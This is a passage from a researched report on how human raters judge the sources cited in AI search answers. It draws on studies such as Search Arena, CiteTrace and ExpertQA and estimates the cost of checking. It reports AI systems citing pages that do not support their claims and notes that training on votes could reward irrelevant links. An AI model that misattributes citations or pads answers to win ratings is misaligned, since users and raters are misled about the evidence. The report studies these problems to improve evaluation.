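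Users asked for a specific fact in only 19.3% of their questions. In many of the others, they asked for a recommendation or an analysis, which may have no single correct answer. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

To find out what went with winning, Miroyan and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that turns a difference in reward scores into a probability. They added a term for a difference between the two answers:

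P(a user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + β × d))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the overall strengths of the two AI systems, and d is the normalised difference in some feature, such as the number of citations. β measures how strongly votes are associated with that feature. Including the systems' strengths helps prevent a feature from seeming popular only because a popular system has it.

The last column below shows each coefficient as a probability for two equally strong systems whose answers differ by one unit of d. Because d is normalised, one unit doesn't represent a fixed number of words or links.

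| Feature that answer A has more of | β | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Citations of any kind | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claims | 0.29 | 57% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | 57% |
| Technology sites | 0.073 | 52% |
| Blogs and community sites | 0.061 | 52% |
| Social media | 0.057 | 51% |
| Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48% |

### Do irrelevant citations win votes?

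The figures for supporting and irrelevant citations come from only about 800 conversations. Miroyan and colleagues had an AI model split each answer in these conversations into claims and classify the page cited for each claim as supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant. Contradicting citations had no significant link with votes, possibly because there were too few of them to detect one.

The researchers found that many of the irrelevant citations came close to supporting the claim. The page might be on a related subject, or the claim might differ slightly from what the page said. A user who didn't open the link could easily have assumed that it supported the claim.

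If these coefficients reflect cause and effect, a system trained on such votes would learn to add links whether or not they supported its claims. But Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational. Users may, for example, have voted for longer answers without paying attention to the links. Longer answers usually make more claims and so have more citations of every kind, including irrelevant ones.

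Users may also have preferred the information that a search turned up. In a separate test, Miroyan and colleagues hid the citations and compared a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could search the web with one that couldn't. Users still significantly preferred the searching version for questions about facts, though not overall.

The systems that cited the most sources did not always win. The two with the highest win rates were both reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and reasoning models generally cited fewer sources than comparable systems. Miroyan and colleagues think they cite fewer because they filter out irrelevant pages first.

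### Voters' choice of sources

The coefficients for source types are small, and they are weak evidence about credibility. Miroyan and colleagues sorted websites by matching their addresses against a list. The American news category includes both the *New York Times* and Breitbart, so even a strong preference for news would not show whether voters preferred the more reliable outlet. The community category includes any address containing "blog", regardless of who wrote the page.

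The Wikipedia category also contains wikiHow, a site of practical guides. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers that cited Wikipedia and suggest that the coefficient is negative because the articles were often too long and general for the question, or because the user wanted recent news. In one example, a user who asked about sports news preferred an answer citing a news outlet's sports pages, which were more up to date. That is a sensible preference, and it doesn't imply that voters thought Wikipedia was inaccurate.

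Yang (2025) looked at quality more directly and found no significant link between which answers users preferred and the quality or political leaning of the news sources cited. This result doesn't rule out a small preference for better outlets, but such an analysis should have had a fair chance of detecting a strong one.

Votes may not closely match accuracy either. Miroyan and colleagues tested ten of the systems on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. All ten got between 89% and 93% right, yet their win rates in Search Arena ranged from 29% to 67%. The system with the lowest win rate, a small version of GPT-4o, was slightly more accurate than the one with the highest (91.2% vs. 90.6%). Systems can therefore get very different shares of the vote while being about equally accurate on factual questions. Most users asked other kinds of question, though,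 so these results don't show that they chose badly.

### Real links and random links

An experiment can separate the effect of a citation from the effect of the answer it comes with. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people recruited through Prolific each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT, were at most three sentences long, and had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group.

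The researchers added the links after the answers were written, so the links had no influence on the text. Some participants got the top Google results for the answer they were reading, and others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions. The links appeared as plain numbers, such as [1], and participants had to move the mouse over a number to see the web address.

Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, and people trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

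The number of citations had a small effect on trust, and the published test statistic implies that it accounted for less than 1% of the variation. The test treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten of them, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

Participants looked at an address for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%, although 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one. This makes the result for random links less surprising, because someone who never moved the mouse over a citation number saw the same thing whether the link was relevant or random. The lower trust in random links must therefore have come from the minority who checked (and who may have stayed suspicious of later answers) or from chance differences between the groups.

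Trust was lower for answers whose citations people checked. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that people check when they already doubt the answer. An unconvincing web address could also have caused the doubt, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations because participants chose when to check. Random links seem to stop raising trust once someone checks them. Answers with checked random links averaged 7.55 for trust, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, and the difference was not significant.

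Even the people who checked saw only a web address, which is a surface cue. The experiment didn't measure whether they would open the page or whether they could tell a credible site from a poor one on the same subject.

In Search Arena, answers with more citations won more often. Ding's experiment changed only the links, and increasing them from one to five made no difference to trust. This fits the idea that Search Arena's voters were partly rewarding fuller answers. However, rating trust in a three-sentence answer is a different task from choosing between two long ones.

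### Volunteers and paid raters

Neither Search Arena's users nor Ding's participants were doing the job of a rater whom a developer hires and trains. Search Arena's users were unpaid and had no instructions for judging sources. Ding's participants received two dollars each to give their own impressions, also without any rules to apply.

Paid raters might be better than Search Arena's users at noticing irrelevant citations. WebGPT's raters, for example, had instructions to mark how well the references supported each claim, which makes it harder to be impressed by the number of links. But Search Arena's users knew why they had asked their questions. A paid rater usually has to guess what someone else wanted, and may not know whether a recent news report would have been more useful than an encyclopedia. Only a study of paid raters could show which of these differences matters more.

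### The sources that raters face

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Verified Misguidance* that AI systems often cite unsuitable sources or cite sources inaccurately, which gives raters more reason to judge sources. Their dataset, CiteTrace, contains answers from ten AI systems to 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They judged 761,495 citations, classing 27.1% of the sources as unsuitable for their subject and 30.6% of the citations as unfaithful to the cited page.

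The two problems mostly affected different citations. The published breakdown implies that only about 49% of citations passed both tests.

These figures don't describe AI answers in general. Seo and colleagues deliberately chose 28 forums on subjects such as medicine, law and home improvement, where answering takes expertise and companies have a motive to influence the answers. They collected the answers between March 26 and April 9, 2026, and AI search products change quickly.

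### How a source becomes unsuitable

Seo and colleagues didn't assess the reliability of each website. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, read the cited page and its address and assigned it to one of ten subjects and one of six types of source. A table then gave the combination a score from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 meant that the source was unsuitable. These are six of the ten rows:

| Subject of the page | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
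|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Programming and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Technical subjects | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

A forum gets the top score for programming, where other users can test a solution, and the bottom score for medicine, where anonymous advice can be dangerous.

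However, every page of the same type and subject gets the same score. A retired lighthouse engineer's blog about lamps would score 2 as a technical blog, even if it included scans of the maintenance records. An article in a predatory medical journal could score 5 if the model classified it as peer-reviewed research. So could a page from the American College of Pediatricians, because the "official" type includes professional associations. The model classified each site using only its own page and address, which is a form of vertical reading, so it could make the same mistake as the historians and students who trusted the College's site.

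To check the table, Seo and colleagues asked 100 specialists, ten for each subject, to score the combinations in it. The specialists agreed closely, and their consensus was within two points of the table on every combination. To check the model, three people labelled samples of 200 pages. The model matched their majority label 83.5% of the time for subject and 83.0% for source type. The corresponding kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.82 and 0.80.

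If mistakes on the two labels were independent, the model would get both right about 69% of the time. But many mistakes wouldn't affect the result. Medicine and law have identical scores, for example, so confusing them makes no difference. The samples also contained extra examples of rare categories, so agreement on ordinary pages could be higher.

These checks show that specialists accept the table as a rule of thumb and that people would mostly apply the same labels, but not that the pages marked unsuitable were wrong. In medicine, law and finance, 38.3% of sources were marked unsuitable, compared with 21.1% in other subjects, but the table is also much stricter about those three. For everyday life, shopping and social subjects, it doesn't count any type of source as unsuitable.

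### Missing pages

Seo and colleagues describe their failure rates as lower bounds because they couldn't retrieve 36.8% of the cited pages, and forums and blogs were the hardest to load. But they also lost many PDF files. They note in their appendix that these often came from research and official sources, and that leaving them out makes the rate of unsuitable sources look higher. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 27.1%.

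A 2026 audit found that websites cited in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results, scored higher on credibility than those on the first page of ordinary results. CiteTrace's less favourable finding can also be true, because the audit compared AI citations with ordinary search results, while CiteTrace compared them with a fixed standard that many of those results might also fail.

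### When the page doesn't back the claim

To judge faithfulness, the same AI model compared the sentences before a citation with the text of the cited page and chose one of five labels:

| Label | Share of citations | Counted as unfaithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 61.2% | No |
| Amplified: the answer is more certain or general than the page | 7.1% | No |
| Contradicted: the page argues the opposite | 1.1% | No |
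| Misattributed: the page has only loosely related content | 6.1% | Yes |
| Fabricated: the claim is not on the page | 24.5% | Yes |

The 30.6% figure leaves out contradicted claims, which most raters would surely mark as failures. Only 61.2% of the citations had full support. The model agreed with the majority of three human judges on 90.5% of 200 sampled citations.

The "fabricated" label can also be too harsh. In one example, GPT-5 cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the claim that about 99.4% of people infected with COVID-19 survived. The model labelled the claim fabricated because the figure wasn't on the page. But the page estimated 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which gives a survival rate of about 99.4%. A rater who did the division might reasonably accept the number, though not necessarily the opinion that GPT-5 added to it.

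When Claude Haiku 4.5 explained why people shouldn't exercise after donating blood, it repeated a fitness company's blog almost word for word. The citation was faithful, but the blog got the lowest score for a medical subject.

These examples fit the two systems' overall results:

| System | Citations to official bodies | Unsuitable sources | Unfaithful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.8% | 8.0% | 42.3% |
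| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 30.1% | 12.3% |

Raters would tend to favour GPT-5 if they looked only at the names of the sources, and Claude Haiku if they only compared claims with the cited pages. The gap in faithfulness to the cited pages is less certain than it looks, because Seo and colleagues extracted the sentences differently for different companies. For OpenAI's systems, they took the last two sentences before each citation, the first of which might not have been based on the cited page. For Anthropic's, they used blocks of text that the company's software returned.

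Depending on the system, between 2% and 16% of citations pointed to pages that the researchers could never reach. One of these pages was an official US climate report whose website had closed the year before. A rater who finds a dead link can't confirm that the source supports the claim, but shouldn't assume that the source was invented.

### Is it 96% or 90% of users?

According to the abstract of *Verified Misguidance*, up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation, but the figure in the introduction is up to 90%. Neither figure is really a share of users, because the researchers themselves sent the questions to the AI systems and no users took part.

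The detailed results give the share of answers in which at least one citation failed a test. Failures on a third test, which checked whether the page's purpose suited the question, also count, and 5.1% of citations failed it. The share ranged from 71.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.1% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast, and averaged about 88% across the ten systems. The 96% figure is therefore correct for the worst system. The 90% figure doesn't match the highest value in the results and may be left over from an earlier draft.

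When answers contain many citations, the share with at least one failed citation is almost inevitably high. If each citation had an independent 25% chance of failing, an answer with ten citations would contain at least one failure about 94% of the time. One failure among ten may do no harm, especially if the other nine citations support the main point, so a rater needs to know whether the answer depends on the citation that failed.

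### Two answers that look alike

Raters often can't see these differences in the answers themselves. When Seo and colleagues asked how much vitamin A a gram of fish oil contains, all ten systems concluded that ordinary fish-oil supplements contain very little. All five of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations were faithful to the cited pages, but neither of Gemini 3 Flash's two was. One question with so few links is little evidence about either system in general. But a rater who compared only the two answers' conclusions would have rated them equally, and one who counted links would have correctly preferred Claude's answer, but only because it had more of them.

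## How much source checking can a rater afford, and which rating rules help?

A rater has time to look quickly at every source in a typical cited answer or to check one or two thoroughly, but rarely to check them all thoroughly. Rating rules can help raters spend that time on the sources that matter most. Researchers have tested few such rules on people who rate AI answers.

### Seven minutes or twenty-seven

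Google's AI Overviews cite about eight sources each on average, according to WashU (2026), a Washington University in St. Louis report on an audit of 55,393 searches. In Wineburg and McGrew's study, fact-checkers took an average of 51 seconds to find the organisation that ran minimumwage.com, and 3 minutes 25 seconds to find the public relations firm behind it. At those speeds, checking sources would take this long:

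| What the rater finds out | One source | Eight sources | Two answers with eight sources each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent organisation | 51 s | 7 min | 14 min |
| The organisation's backer | 3 min 25 s | 27 min | 55 min |

These figures are rough because they come from a single website that hid its backer. A rater needs no time to identify a famous newspaper. But most raters would be slower than professional fact-checkers, and some would never find the backer.

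The rating tasks with published times take much less than 55 minutes. WebGPT's raters took about ten minutes to compare two answers, including reading them and marking each claim. In *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), specialists earned $15 an hour and spent an average of 13.83 minutes rating each AI answer, at a cost of about $3.46. The answers averaged 5.79 claims, so the specialists spent about 2.4 minutes per claim judging its relevance, correctness, support and source, and rewriting it if necessary. Tracing the backers of eight sources would add about $6.83 per answer, roughly tripling the cost.

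Tracing the backers of two sources takes about as long as finding the parent organisations of eight sources. If the claim that decides which answer is better rests on an unfamiliar site, the rater should probably spend the time on that site. A quick look at every source makes more sense when no single claim matters that much.

### What imperfect checking achieves

Seo and colleagues classed 27.1% of the sources in their dataset as unsuitable for their subject. Suppose a rater rejects 60% of unsuitable sources and wrongly rejects 20% of the others. Both rates are invented, but they show what a moderately good rater would achieve with 10,000 sources:

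| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsuitable** | 1,084 | 1,626 | 2,710 |
| **Suitable** | 5,832 | 1,458 | 7,290 |
| **Total** | 6,916 | 3,084 | 10,000 |

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an accepted source is unsuitable:

(0.271 × 0.4) / (0.271 × 0.4 + 0.729 × 0.8) ≈ 0.157.

Checking lowers the share of unsuitable sources from 27.1% to 15.7%, but 47% of the rejected sources were suitable.

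If an answer has eight accepted sources and the errors are independent, all eight are suitable about 26% of the time (0.843 to the eighth power). Without any checking, the figure would be 8%. If the rater caught 80% of unsuitable sources instead of 60%, it would rise from 26% to 49%.

### When errors are shared

Errors within an answer are probably not independent, because one search system usually picks all the sources. Seo and colleagues attribute 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality to differences between AI companies, although they compared only ten systems from five companies.

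If errors clustered as much as possible, an answer's eight accepted sources would be either all suitable or all unsuitable. With 15.7% of accepted sources unsuitable overall, about 84% of answers would have only suitable sources and 16% would have only unsuitable ones. If errors were independent, almost no answers would have eight unsuitable sources. Real answers presumably fall somewhere in between. The more the errors cluster, the more a rater can learn about an answer's other sources by checking one or two thoroughly.

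If three raters judged each source independently and the majority decided, the share of unsuitable sources among those accepted would fall from 15.7% to 12.7%, and wrongful rejections would fall from 20% to about 10%. But raters can share errors, and if all three made the same mistakes, the developer would pay three times as much for no improvement.

### How well tested are the rules?

Here is the closest evidence for five rules that a developer might give raters:

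| Rule | Closest evidence | From ratings of AI answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Search outside the site | Controlled trials with students and the public | No |
| Use specialists | Specialists rated AI answers, but no ordinary raters did the same task for comparison | Partly |
| Score support and credibility separately | The two often fail on different citations | Partly |
| Record the type of source | People classify sources consistently | Partly |
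| Allow "cannot judge" | People use similar options in other tasks | No |

None of this evidence compares raters of AI answers who followed a rule with similar raters who did not. The rules are reasonable choices, but their effect on the quality of ratings is unknown.

### Searching outside the site

Google already requires its search raters to look beyond the page they are rating. These raters evaluate web pages and search results, and Google uses their ratings to measure and improve its search engine. Their instructions, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), are 182 pages long, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025). The September 2025 edition was still current in April 2026, according to the marketing blog TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026).

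For every page-quality rating, the rater must research the website's reputation. If someone else created the content, the rater should also research that person or organisation. Google suggests searches that leave out the site's own pages, such as "ibm -site:ibm.com". One of Wineburg's historians could have used this technique when all her search results came from the organisation she was investigating. Raters also have to watch for other pages that the site's owner controls, such as its social media accounts.

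The guidelines treat reputation as specific to a subject, so a site may be a good source of funny videos and a bad source of financial advice. They also warn that a harmful page can imitate a scientific paper, and they tell raters not to mark a page down just because it has advertisements.

The guidelines are unusually fair to niche sources because they treat having little or no reputation information about a small website as "not indicative of high or low quality". The rater should instead pay more attention to other evidence, such as the effort and originality of the content. First-hand experience can also count in a page's favour. The keeper's log would therefore lose nothing for being obscure. The invented Port Ansel Heritage Trust could get the lowest rating if the rater recognised that its forty machine-written articles were copies made without effort.

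Google sets stricter standards for "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which include health and financial security. If a page on such a topic doesn't identify who is responsible for it, the rater can give it the lowest rating. An anonymous page on lighthouse history gets more leeway than one on cancer treatment, which seems sensible because mistakes about cancer can do more harm.

Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* says that raters often compare two sets of results side by side, much as AI raters compare two answers. Google says it reviews, tests and evaluates every change to the guidelines, but that doesn't show how much the reputation rule improves ratings. The best evidence for searching outside the site still comes from trials of lateral reading, which found modest average gains.

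A developer would also have to adapt the rule, because a page-quality task covers only one page. Under the guidelines, raters should spend "a few minutes" on the page's main content and also research its reputation. At three minutes each, reading eight sources would take 24 minutes, not counting the reputation research.

### Hiring specialists

Specialists may recognise sources that other raters would have to look up. For ExpertQA, 484 people in 32 fields evaluated AI answers to questions they had written themselves. All had formal education and at least three years' experience in their field. The questions were often highly specific, such as why gallic acid binds to a certain form of iron.

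The specialists rated each source as reliable, somewhat reliable or not reliable at all. About 51% of medical claims cited sources that did not get the top rating. Malaviya and colleagues describe these sources as unreliable, but the figure includes "somewhat reliable" ones, which the instructions define as often containing factual information. Under the same instructions, a claim with several sources could count as reliably sourced even if only some of them were reliable.

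Sources from Google Search got considerably better reliability ratings than those from Sphere, a fixed collection of web pages. For a question about breast cancer, Sphere returned a blog comment. A developer may therefore improve sources more cheaply by changing what the AI system searches than by paying raters to reject bad results.

To check the ratings in ExpertQA, Malaviya and colleagues reviewed answers to 60 questions in medicine and 60 in engineering, and agreed with more than 85% of the specialists' ratings on most measures. But usually only one specialist rated each answer, so the dataset can't show how often two specialists would disagree. ExpertQA shows that specialists can do this work for about $3.46 an answer, but not that they do it better than trained generalists, because non-specialists didn't rate the same answers.

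Specialists can also be unfamiliar with a source in their own field. A cardiologist may know the main heart journals but not a small Malawian one, and would have to research it like anyone else.

### Separate scores for support and credibility

ExpertQA's specialists judged support and reliability separately. Their instructions were to mark a claim as supported if the page backed it up, even if the page was unreliable. Separate ratings make it clear when a reliable source doesn't support the claim it is cited for. When GPT-4 answered without searching, for example, it often cited plausible sites, such as nasa.gov for astronomy, but the pages usually did not match the claim.

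The WashU audit found a milder version of this problem. AI Overviews generally cited credible sites, but about 11% of their verifiable claims were either unsupported or contradicted by the cited pages. The researchers call this an upper limit because they could not collect all the content of forum threads and videos, and some pages may have changed.

A support score alone would also miss many unsuitable sources. Seo and colleagues found that 19.8% of all citations failed only their test of source suitability, and 22.2% failed only the test of faithfulness to the page. At least 73% of the unsuitable sources were therefore cited faithfully.

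In an Icelandic evaluation, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), reviewers could also say why a source was unfit. Five experts judged each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and could separately flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant. These reasons call for different remedies, since an irrelevant page from a good publisher is a search error, not a reason to distrust the publisher. For local articles that editors had already vetted, reviewers could only flag that an article was outdated, so their flags could not reveal mistakes in the original vetting.

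Separate scores improve training only if the developer uses them. WebGPT's reward model learned mainly from raters' overall verdicts.

### Asking what type of source it is

A rater could record whether a source is an official body, a research paper, a news outlet, a forum, a blog or a company. This usually takes less time than judging its credibility. Three people who labelled samples from Seo and colleagues' CiteTrace dataset agreed closely, with scores of at least 0.81 on each kind of label, where 1 is perfect agreement.

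A source's type can help a rater decide what to check first. Blogs, social media and company sites made up about half of all citations in CiteTrace. A rater who did a quick check of only these types would check about four of every eight sources, which would take 3 minutes 24 seconds. But the rater could miss a lobbying group posing as a research institute, because it disguises its type.

A rating rule would be more useful if it required raters to name the source's type and then explain how this particular source could know what it claims. The type alone should not decide the score, because good and bad sources can be of the same type.

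### Letting raters say "cannot judge"

A rater who finds nothing about a source has to guess if the only choices are "reliable" and "unreliable". ExpertQA let specialists answer "unsure" about whether a claim was correct but not about whether its source was reliable. When given such an option, a quarter of the Michigan faculty members who examined a predatory journal said they were unsure.

If raters used "cannot judge" for half of the 1,458 suitable sources they would otherwise reject, wrongful rejections would fall by 729. They would also use it for some unsuitable sources they would otherwise have rejected, so the net effect depends on how accurate their guesses would have been. Busy raters might choose it to avoid work. A developer could ask raters to record what they searched for, and could send the sources they couldn't judge to a specialist.

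The developer also has to decide how to use these ratings in training. If "cannot judge" lowers an answer's score, the reward model will still learn to penalize niche sources. Leaving a source the rater couldn't judge out of the credibility score is fairer, provided another rater can examine it.

### Can an AI system judge the sources?

An AI assistant could save raters time, but early tests suggest that language models also relied on weak cues. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models two conflicting passages from the web on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded which passage each answer followed. The models mostly followed the passage that seemed more relevant to the question. Scientific references and a neutral tone made little difference.

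Ignoring references is not always a mistake, since anyone can add them, but relevance is even easier to fake. Wan and colleagues made a passage substantially more persuasive to models by adding a line at the top stating that the text was about the question. They did not show the models web addresses or dates, so the test measured how the models weighed text, not whether they could recognise a good publisher.

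In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had three models classify the reliability of 2,302 news sites from the text of their home pages. The models identified 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rated unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also called 33% of the reliable sites unreliable. All three models called reliable right-leaning outlets unreliable more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones.

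The models' explanations for their ratings used terms such as "neutral language" and "sensationalism". These are plausible signs of quality, but a careful deceiver can write in a neutral tone. Like members of the public, the models did best with clearly good or clearly bad outlets. Of the sites that Media Bias/Fact Check gave medium credibility, GPT-4o mini rated 75% unreliable.

A later version of the research compared six models with experts and ordinary people. MindBlog's *The illusion of judgment in LLMs* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that models often match expert ratings but may rely on word associations instead of reasoning about the context. If so, they could do worse on niche sources, where the familiar associations may not apply.

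In the newer CiteTrace project, GPT-4o mini matched most human labels for a source's type and subject. Assigning those labels is a narrower task than judging whether a particular source is credible. The results also come from older models, which mostly judged text researchers gave them. A current system that can search the web might read laterally and do much better, but a developer would need to test it on sources whose quality people have already established.

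Even an accurate assistant may not improve a rater's judgment. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues found in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* that AI fact-checks did not necessarily help people tell true headlines from false ones. When the AI wrongly labelled a true headline false, people believed it less. An assistant that shows raters a news report about a site's owner may therefore be safer than one that gives the site a score, because raters can check the report. The assistant should also use a different search system from the one behind the answer, or it may miss the keeper's log for the same reason the answer did.
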